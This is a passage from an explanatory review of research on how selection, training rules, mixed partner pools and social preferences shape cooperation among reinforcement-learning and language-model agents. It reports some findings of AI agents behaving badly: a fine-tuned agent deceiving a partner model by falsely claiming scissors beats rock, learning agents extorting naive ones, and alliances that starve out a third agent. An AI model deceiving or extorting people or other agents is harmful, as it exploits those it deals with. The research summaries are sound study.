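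Biologists have been more skeptical of competition between groups as an explanation for cooperation. Free riders do better than cooperators inside every mixed group, so cooperation can collapse within groups before more cooperative groups can replace less cooperative ones. Hamilton wrote that such explanations should be treated with reserve until mathematical models supported them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, work in the 1960s by G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith convinced most biologists that group selection was a weak force. In AI training, however, designers can choose how strongly groups compete and how often their members mix.

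Cooperation may not always require assortment. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* (Doncaster, Jackson and Watson, 2013) shows that costly altruism can evolve if the environment makes defectors compete with one another, because defecting then brings less benefit. Similarly, in *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), populations of self-copying computer programs that could steal energy from each other settled at low levels of theft, even when the programs mixed freely. In the paper's theoretical model, a thief's chance of survival drops steeply once stealing reaches the point of starvation.

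### Evolving the reward itself

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes et al., 2019) combines selection with reinforcement learning. Agents play in groups of five in one of two small video games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth one point each, but the apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and they stop growing once a patch is bare. In both games, an agent can give up one point to tag another, which then loses 50.

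Each agent learns from the points it earns plus an *intrinsic reward*, which a small neural network computes from the recent scores of all five players. This network represents the agent's social preference, meaning how much it gains or loses in training when others do well. The agent's policy learns quickly, from every stretch of play, while the reward network's weights change much more slowly, through selection. The program keeps a population of 50 agents, tracks how many points each earns over many episodes, and copies the settings of the successful ones with small random changes. Only points from the game count towards survival, so an agent gains no direct advantage from receiving intrinsic reward for other agents' apples.

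The team compared two ways of forming groups. Random matching picks five agents at random. Assortative matching ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup the ranking uses the time an agent spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest it uses how far the agent's score fell below the group average.

| Matching | Reward network | Total score in Cleanup | Total score in Harvest |
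|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Falls to about 0 | About 400, the yield when everyone picks as fast as possible |
| Random | Separate for each agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | Separate for each agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the whole group | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

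Sorting agents had no effect without a reward network, probably because agents that learn only from their own points learn to pick apples whoever their companions are. Separate reward networks had little effect under random matching, because selection tended to make them selfish. Cooperation appeared when agents could acquire a social preference and those with cooperative preferences interacted with each other, as the theory of assortment predicts.

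The *shared reward network* removes the need to know who is cooperative. Reward networks and policies evolve in separate populations. In each episode, all five players use the same reward network but have their own policies. Policies are selected by their own player's score, and reward networks by the group's total score. A reward network that makes the players selfish lowers the group's total, so selection removes it. Group selection therefore acts on the reward networks while the policies still compete individually. This method did as well as an earlier one in which researchers hand-coded an aversion to unequal rewards into the agents.

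The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple preference for other agents to receive rewards was enough. In Harvest, the network evolved two large weights of opposite sign, which the team reads as a more complex preference, perhaps needed to stop agents from overpicking.

So selection produced the social part of the reward without a person writing it. This is useful to a designer who cannot work out in advance how much agents should care about one another. But the designer still chose a great deal, including what information the reward network receives and the rule that networks are selected according to the group's total. That rule expresses what the designer wants, so the method is closer to reward specification than it first appears.

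The experiments also gave every agent exact knowledge of the others' rewards, which real agents rarely have. Replacing recent rewards with each agent's predicted future rewards made the results worse and less stable. Because all five players in an episode always had the same reward network, the results don't show how these agents would do among players without it.

### Selection on language models

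Experimenters can apply selection to language model agents without any training, by copying and rewriting each agent's instructions. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early example that used now-outdated models. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to repay it. But the donor sees how the recipient has treated others, which makes reputation possible. After each game, the richer half survives, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. The process runs for ten generations.

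Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies punished free riders in increasingly elaborate ways and took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o's populations became less trusting over the generations. Runs of the same model also diverged, depending on which strategies happened to appear at the start. Even so, the results show that selection can push different models in opposite directions in the same game.

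However, the design leaves open whether selection causes the changes in the population. New agents rewrite the survivors' strategies, and a language model may tend to make them more generous or more cautious each time. If it does, the population will change even if survival has nothing to do with success.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. The agents do arithmetic, but the method also applies to cooperation. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earns 100 units for answering a sum. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In another, wrong answers carry no penalty, but each token (a word or fragment of a word) the agent writes costs 1 unit. Agents that go bankrupt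 are removed, and agents with rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replace them. A third condition removes two agents at random each round and copies random survivors, so performance doesn't affect survival. The team ran each condition ten times.

In the accuracy market, where mistakes cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the control, which had no selection, it rose from 38% to 67%. The control's rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was large enough to suggest that rewriting alone pushed prompts towards more careful work. The gap between 94% and 67%, which was significant, is therefore a better estimate of selection's effect than the full increase. Agents in the accuracy market also wrote longer answers by the end, but not significantly longer than those in the control, so the team did not attribute that change to selection.

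Where tokens cost money, accuracy fell to 10%, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Shorter answers cost less, but they are also less accurate because the model does less working. Prompts that began as ordinary instructions became orders such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents did not know the payment rule, so they could not have been scheming. Selecting for high group scores could likewise change other traits that accompany the selected behaviour. Dan Hendrycks describes pressures of this kind in arguing that selection favours selfish AI.

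### Cooperative strategies in small and large groups

Experiments on cooperation can also use a population's starting shares as a no-selection baseline. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. One model from each provider then turned that provider's strategies into code. Twelve agents go through a *Moran process*, which repeatedly replaces one agent with a copy of another until only one attitude remains. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied. If scores made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

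When all three attitudes began with four agents each, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. The aggressive attitude won less than a third of runs in every combination, and only 2% for Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT with the plainest prompt. When eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive, chance would have given them 67% of runs, but they won less than that in every combination. This is good evidence that selection worked against aggression. Selection against aggression weakened when one action in ten went wrong at random. Starting from eight aggressive agents, the aggressive attitude then won between 52% and 77% of runs, and exceeded its starting share in three combinations.

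The outcome depended heavily on how the experimenter asked for the strategies. With the plain prompt, Claude's aggressive majority won 12% of runs. After Claude criticised and improved its own strategies, the aggressive majority won 59%, because the aggressive strategies had become nearly as profitable as the cooperative ones.

These are two-player games, in which a strategy can respond to a particular partner. That is harder in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to be either Collective or Selfish. The model writes a strategy in code. Users' agents then play in random groups of 4 or 64, seeing only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Each user then compares scores with one other user and may copy that user's choices. The chance of copying is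 50% if their scores are equal, rising to at most 73% if the other user did better and falling to no less than 27% if the other did worse. Occasional random changes keep all the options available. The simulation runs 100 times for each setting, with 2,000 generations per run.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
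| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that can run out | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Random changes favour neither attitude, so without selection the Collective share would average one half. Selection pushed it below half in five of the six settings, including every game with large groups. In the sixth, the shared resource game in groups of 4, it ended slightly above half.

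Even with random grouping, cooperative agents receive more cooperation, because the strategies respond to what the group did last round. Four Collective agents can keep cooperating for all 20 rounds, while a group with a Selfish member may stop. Willis and colleagues describe this as group selection. Without that response, random grouping shouldn't help cooperators by Fletcher and Doebeli's arithmetic, since on average it gives them no better company than defectors. In a group of 64, one more defector hardly changes the count that everyone sees, and an all-cooperator group almost never forms by chance. Stronger selection, in which users copy better-scoring peers more reliably, generally reduced the Collective share further.

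Small groups helped in that study because there were many of them, and successful ones could spread their behaviour. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines selection when one small group is the whole population. Models contribute towards a common target that protects the group from a likely loss. Within a single group, the model that contributes least always does better than the others, so selection favoured the lowest contributor, Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, against 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In groups of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead at moderate and high risk. The favoured models also changed under weak selection or when the experimenters removed one of the candidates. A designer who wants selection to support cooperation should therefore let many small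 groups compete, and should be wary of ranking agents only against others in their own group.

### What the models bring with them

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight agents that hunt, gather, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children in a prehistoric world. Prompts assign two agents to each of four moral types, and children inherit their parents' type. *Universal* agents help everyone, *reciprocal* agents help those who return it, *kin-focused* agents help only family, and *selfish* agents help nobody. Universal agents survived to the end of 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents 10, kin-focused agents 8 and selfish agents 4.

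Which agents survived most often depended on the food supply and on whether agents could see one another's moral types. With plentiful food and visible types, kin-focused agents survived most often, in six of eight runs, partly because they took help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own families. With scarce food, reciprocal agents survived in three of four runs and kin-focused agents in none. When agents couldn't see one another's types, universal agents survived in all four runs because nobody mistook them for enemies, while reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged potential allies. Selfish agents also attacked each other when food was scarce, since each saw the others as rivals. This resembles the mechanism Doncaster and colleagues describe, in which competition among defectors makes altruism relatively more successful.

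The evidence that cooperation wins in this world is still weak. Most settings had only four runs, each type began with two agents, and there was no control in which survival was independent of moral type, so chance could account for some of the pattern. The design also put selfish agents at a disadvantage, because children are born with very little health and usually need food from their parents, and the team defined selfish parents as those who give none.

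In all these experiments the model supplies the variation that selection acts on, which is a large part of why results differ between models. When Willis and colleagues asked models for collective strategies in the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated in 68% of test situations, GPT-5.4 Mini's in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's in 39%. Models also differ in how well they write aggressive strategies and in how they revise what they read. Where the same model wrote both the strategy and the code, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, its programming ability may also affect the outcome. Much of the behaviour may come from how the model interprets its situation. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents had no instructions about how to behave. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions under moderate pressure to survive, and disappeared when every agent survived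 but had to compete for mates.

A model's place in one ranking is therefore a poor guide to its place in another. Vallinder and Hughes found GPT-4o the least cooperative of their three models. Zúñiga Bolívar found its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini, the most cooperative of four, with cooperative strategies taking over in as many as 70% of runs. Yet when Willis and colleagues simulated a disaster game with groups of 64, 80% of users ended up with the Selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini. Changes between model generations may explain some of these differences, but the last two results come from the same model in different games under different selection rules.

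Selection in these language-model experiments acted on prompts, strategies or the choice of model, and never on a model's weights. When Willis and colleagues ran their groups, code that the models had written earlier played in their place. A system designer can use such experiments to learn which instructions are likely to spread among users who copy one another, and the evolved instructions are easy to read. The experiments are poor evidence that selection can give a model a cooperative disposition. That would require changing the weights, for instance by gradient learning against a mixed pool of co-players. If a user replaces an evolved prompt with a new one, the model goes back to the tendencies it had before.

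## Training against varied co-players

Reinforcement learning, unlike selection on prompts, changes a model's weights, so it could in principle give the model a lasting tendency to cooperate. In social dilemmas, however, it usually teaches agents to defect, and several research groups have tried to prevent this by changing whom an agent plays or how it learns from them.

### What ordinary training does to language models

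Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The team called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't repeat what they had read about it.

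In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. They state their claims at the same time, and if they claim more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Over many rounds, both do best if each claims only the items it values more.

In Trust-and-Split, two players claim shares of ten coins without knowing what the coins are worth to them. Each player holds a secret rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their claims, and they see each other's hands afterwards. Cooperating means telling the truth about one's hand and leaving all the coins to the other player when that player has the winning hand.

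Each model played against itself, and each side learned only from its own score. In all three games, every model ended up with about the payoff that two greedy players get. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first, but less as training went on. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. Each got five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Leaving all ten coins to the player with the better hand would have given an average of 50.

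Models differ a great deal before any such training. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also changed unpredictably between versions of a model. Experiments by Piche and colleagues suggest that starting out cooperative does little to keep a model cooperative once a developer trains it on its own score in games like these, although the experiments covered only models of up to about eight billion parameters.

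### Changing the learning rule

Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had developed for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. It is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which a learner takes into account how its own actions affect what its partner learns. The earliest method of this kind, LOLA (2018), simulated the partner's next learning step and worked out how to influence it. The amount of computation this requires grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for a language model. Advantage Alignment needs only a small change to the usual training formula.

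An action's *advantage* is how much more reward it leads to than the agent would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

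Here γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracketed sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most. The added term favours actions that are good for the partner if the game has gone well for the agent, and actions that are bad for the partner if it has gone badly.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about 2.1, so training makes cooperation more likely even though its advantage for the agent is negative. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is about −4.1, and training discourages cooperation much more strongly than the current advantage of −1 would alone.

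The formula assumes that the partner learns to raise its own score and chooses higher-scoring actions more often. If the agent is generous after rounds that went well for it, the partner's actions in those rounds become more valuable to the partner, which will then repeat them more often. Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way play something close to Tit for Tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

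The designer changes the learning rule but leaves the rules of the game, the payoffs and the agent's own goal of a high score as they were. The learning rule needs the partner's advantages during training, so whoever trains the agents must be able to see both sides' rewards. The finished model plays without that information.

Piche and colleagues compared this with a simpler remedy based on reward specification, in which each agent's reward was the sum of both players' scores. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way were excellent partners but helpless against a greedy player.

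| How the agent learned | Average score against itself | Its score against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation and in return lost little to greedy players. They also exploited agents trained on summed scores, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. So a training rule that leads agents to withhold cooperation from defectors also lets them take more from partners who never retaliate.

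The team then froze each finished agent and trained a new one to score as highly as possible against it. The one trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

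The method isn't fully reliable. In each of the two sharing games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Constant mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the rule doesn't push agents away from it once they have settled there.

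Both teams tested mostly two-player games, but Duque and colleagues also had some success with seven agents sharing an orchard. The extension to larger groups adds one such term for each partner, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses it.

Piche and colleagues also varied the partners a little by having the model play an earlier version of itself, saved during training, in half of the games. Without these older partners, the average score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about the greedy level, while scores in the other two games hardly changed. With the older partners but without the added term, every run ended in greedy play. Past versions of one model may not differ enough to produce cooperation by themselves.

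### Extortion

Training against varied co-players can produce cooperation with an ordinary learning rule, but the explanation involves an exploitative strategy. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force an unfair split of the gains from cooperation, which theorists had generally assumed no simple strategy could do.

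Take Axelrod's payoffs again, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. The extortioner looks only at the previous round. It cooperates with probability 0.8 if both players cooperated, 0.1 if it cooperated and its partner defected, and 0.6 if it defected and its partner cooperated. After mutual defection it never cooperates. Over a long game, the averages are:

| What the partner does | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
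|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 1.74 | 2.47 |
| Always cooperates | 2.25 | 3.50 |

Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice the partner's. A partner that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will end up cooperating every time. It then gets 2.25, compared with the 3 it could get with a fair partner, while the extortioner gets more than 3. According to Press and Dyson, only a player who understands what the other is doing can do better, by refusing to cooperate until the terms improve.

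People also give in to extortion. In the lab experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. An AI agent that learned to extort other AI agents might therefore do well by extorting people too.

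Two fixed extortioners do badly against each other. Eventually both defect in the same round, and since neither cooperates again, each then gets 1 per round. Agents that are still learning can escape this, because each one's strategy rewards the other more for cooperating more, so training nudges both towards cooperation.

### Mixing slow and fast learners

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out this mechanism with two kinds of agent playing the prisoner's dilemma. A *naive* agent sees only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. A *learning-aware* agent sees a long history covering many games, and its training counts the rewards from all of them. It can therefore detect that its partner's behavior changes from game to game and learn to influence those changes. Both kinds learn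 to maximize only their own score.

Learning-aware agents trained against naive ones learned to extort them, even if the learning-aware agents started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. In a group that mixed learning-aware and naive agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other without a separate extortion stage. In a group of only learning-aware agents, all kept defecting, because none could watch a partner learn and so discover that rewarding cooperation makes a partner cooperate more.

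The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other but extorted the naive agents in the mixed group. In a two-player version of Cleanup, a game where someone has to leave the orchard to clean polluted water, the naive partner did more of the cleaning. It still earned more than it did alongside agents that had learned by rival methods, so extortion left it better off than open conflict would have. Even so, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other because the group included naive agents they could exploit.

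This approach requires the designer to build two kinds of learner and let one of them observe many games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with a suitable mix of partners can make a single kind of agent fill both roles.

### A mixed pool of unknown partners

Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and remember the whole game. Each learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is never told which kind of partner it has and learns only from its own payoffs.

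The team tested the explanation one link at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out, within a single game, what its partner was doing and to switch to the best reply. This is in-context learning, since the weights don't change during the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. An agent that adapts to whatever pays can be led into cooperating on unfair terms, just like the partner in the table above.
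3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and changes to their weights then reinforced the cooperation from one game to the next.

In the mixed pool, these effects occur together. The random strategies keep the agents adapting during each game, which makes them open to extortion by other learners. Each learning agent thus learns quickly within a game and slowly across games, two roles that Meulemans and colleagues had assigned to separate agents. In ten runs, the learning agents settled into cooperation with each other.

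Two ablations support this account. In one, the team removed the random strategies from the pool, and the learners ended in mutual defection. In the other, they kept the same varied pool but told each agent whom it faced, showing it the five probabilities for a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. The learners again ended in mutual defection. An agent that knows it faces another learner doesn't need to work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves, so the partner has less opportunity to shape its behaviour. Meeting varied partners was therefore not enough, and the agents also had to be unsure which partner they had.

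Weis and colleagues ran these tests with a standard learning algorithm and with their own, in which the agent learns to predict the course of a game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing. For their own method, the ablation without random strategies also changed the games the agents studied before training, so it can't isolate the effect of the random strategies. The standard method didn't have this problem and gave the same result. But it was less stable in the third link of the chain, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection.

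This is the purest case of population design among these experiments, because the designer decides only who plays whom and what they know about each other, and leaves the payoffs and the goal of a high score unchanged. But the results come from small recurrent networks playing one two-move game. The games also had a fixed length, so a player that reasons back from the last round has a motive to defect throughout. The team thinks 100 rounds is long enough that networks this small behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might not.

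Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach will scale because large language models already adapt in context and have learned from very varied material. The greedy language models that Piche and colleagues trained don't settle whether it will. Those models could also adapt in context, but they played only against themselves, a setup similar to the ablation without random strategies.

During training, the agents also learned to defect heavily against fixed partners that did not reciprocate. So they cooperate mainly with partners whose behaviour they can influence, which leaves open whether they give any weight to the partner's interests.

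### Partners who want different things

Partners can also differ in their goals. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, set out to train agents that learn both how and when to cooperate. Baker argues that an agent trained only with cooperative partners has no experience of defection, so its response to an uncooperative person or a badly trained AI is unpredictable. The collapse of the summed-score agents in Trust-and-Split is the kind of failure Baker had in mind.

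In every training game, the program randomly sorts the agents into groups, some of which contain a single agent. Each agent then learns from a weighted average of the scores in its group. If r₁ and r₂ are two agents' scores, agent 1 learns from T₁₁r₁ + T₁₂r₂, where the weights add up to one. The program draws a new random table of weights, T, for each game.

In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. An agent that gives weight w to its own score and 1 − w to its partner's receives 2 if both cooperate and 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2, if it defects against a cooperator. Defecting is better only if w is above two thirds, and the same threshold applies against a defector. The random weights therefore produce some agents inclined to cooperate and others inclined to defect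 in the training games.

Each agent sees the table of weights with random errors added, along with how large the errors are likely to be. The size of the errors varies by agent and by relationship, so one agent may know quite well that its partner shares its interests while the partner has little idea. An agent that cannot tell from the table whether its partner is a friend has to judge by what the partner does. Baker hoped this would teach agents to respond to each other's behaviour, and that they would still do so in the original game.

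For the test, Baker therefore told the agents that each of them cared only about its own score and that there was no uncertainty, then had them play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random preferences mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more against a partner that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Ablations show that the uncertainty during training mattered a great deal.

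| What agents knew about the weights in training | Behaviour in the ordinary game |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own errors, of its own size | Cooperation and strong reciprocity |
| Each agent has its own errors, but all of the same size | Cooperation, often even with a partner that always defects |
| All agents see the same errors | Mutual defection |
| No errors, and group members share rewards almost equally | No reciprocity |

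Baker's results thus fit those of Weis and colleagues, who also lost cooperation when they told agents whom they were facing. Replacing one agent in ten with an earlier version of itself also made reciprocity much more stable. But the standard for reciprocity was lenient. In the comparison with equal sharing, a policy counted as reciprocal if it defected even one more time against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator.

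Baker also tested whether agents used reputation. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. When an agent that had only watched was then paired with a constant cooperator or a constant defector, more often than not it treated its partner as the partner had treated others. In a harder test, an agent played a few rounds with a partner, the partner then played a constant defector, and finally the agent played each of the other two. It cooperated more with its original partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but it was far from distinguishing them perfectly.

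Two further games were about forming teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five players picks another player or sits out. Two players who pick each other get 2 points each. If the choice isn't mutual, the player who made it loses 2 and the player they picked gains 1. Selfish agents never formed teams and scored zero. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted the whole game, although a third player could always try to tempt one of them away.

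In Oasis, three simulated agents can attack each other and compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more reward than selfish ones. In some versions, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Baker treats this as a sign of successful team formation, and it was successful as measured by total reward. But it also shows that training for cooperation can teach agents to cooperate against others. In a mixed group of AI agents and people, the designer would need to know whether such an alliance included the people or excluded them.

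In Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-picking games in which selfish learners do badly, random preferences raised the group's score to about the level of earlier methods. Random preferences worked just as well when they were fully known. The uncertainty central to Baker's method was therefore unnecessary in these two games, though it had been essential in the simpler prisoner's dilemma. The method was also slow, with a thousand rounds of training in Oasis taking about 3.8 million games.

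### Equal and mixed social preferences

Baker's agents get new preferences in every game. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a fixed preference and asked whether a population does better when its members' preferences differ. They used *Social Value Orientation*, a measure from social psychology that uses an angle to describe how a person likes to divide rewards with others. If an agent receives r and the others in its group receive r̄ on average, the angle is the arctangent of r̄/r. An equal split gives 45°, and an agent that gets 4 while the others average 1 has an angle of about 14°.

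Each agent has a target angle and learns from r − w·|target − actual|, its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target, where w sets the weight of the penalty. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means the others get everything.

The team trained populations of 30 agents that played in random groups of five in Cleanup and a version of Harvest where a patch of apples never grows back once an agent eats its last apple. In some populations, all the agents had the same target. In others, targets varied around an average with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. Equality in the table ranges from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same amount).

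| Population | Total reward in Harvest | Equality in Harvest | Total reward in Cleanup | Equality in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total but shared it very unequally. Somebody has to eat the apples for anyone to earn a reward, so most agents specialised in helping while a few specialised in taking, against their own preferences. Agents with such fixed roles are poor evidence of a general cooperative skill. The study therefore also measured the median agent's reward, which a few rich agents cannot raise. It was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

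McKee and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but their comparison also changes the average preference. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and they did not train a uniform population at 75°. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where mixed populations did slightly better in Harvest, but by less than the variation between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped a little in Harvest when the average was high and had no clear effect in Cleanup. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for the benefits of strong but incomplete altruism in these games than for the benefits of variety.

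The preferences affected behaviour in sensible ways. In one high-scoring population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, went to clean before the apples ran out, left the last apple in a patch more often, and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches.

The designer's share of the work differed from one experiment to another.

| Work | What each agent learned from | Partners in training | What else the designer set |
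|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Its own score | Itself and earlier versions of itself | A learning rule that uses the partner's rewards |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Its own score | Naive and learning-aware agents | A learning rule and a long memory for the learning-aware agents |
| Weis and colleagues | Its own score | Other learners and random fixed strategies, half each | No information on who the partner is |
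| Baker | A random mixture of the group's scores | Other learners, and earlier versions one time in ten | Errors that hide the mixture |
| McKee and colleagues | Its own score, less a penalty for missing its target split | Random groups from a population of 30 | The average and spread of the targets |

Baker trained agents on altered rewards and then tested them in the original game, where each agent was rewarded only for its own score. McKee and colleagues tested their agents with the assigned preferences still included in the reward. Their results therefore concern how a group behaves when its members have such preferences, and leave open whether training in a varied group would produce those preferences.

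## Punishment and learned norms

Most of the agents described so far could respond to a selfish partner only by no longer cooperating. That works between two players, but in a larger group it hurts the cooperators as much as the offender. Punishment lets a group single out one member. Suppose four players hold 20 points each, and every point put into a common pot returns 0.4 points to each of the four. A player who keeps all 20 points ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them. If the other players can spend 1 point to deduct 3 from someone, they can cancel that gain by spending 4 points in total.

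*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes laboratory games in which participants paid to punish free riders, and average cooperation rose when the players met repeatedly. This punishment is a *sanction*, an act by which one agent punishes another or shows disapproval. A *norm* is a shared pattern of approved and disapproved behaviour that a group upholds.

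### Who pays for punishing

Punishing brings back the dilemma over policing that Leibo and colleagues described, since each of the three punishers would do better to leave the punishing to the other two. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews solutions to this *second-order free-rider problem*. A group can adopt a *metanorm*, under which members also punish anyone who fails to punish, but then someone has to punish those who ignore the metanorm, and the same problem recurs at every level. Members can instead pay into a punishment fund before the game starts, which exposes non-payers even if nobody has broken a rule yet. This is a step towards a police force, which requires a central authority, and some groups of agents have none that they all trust.

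A group can also reward punishers, for instance by letting them keep what they take. Or punishers can earn a good reputation, which gets them better partners. But agents competing for partners may punish cooperators to make their rivals look worse.

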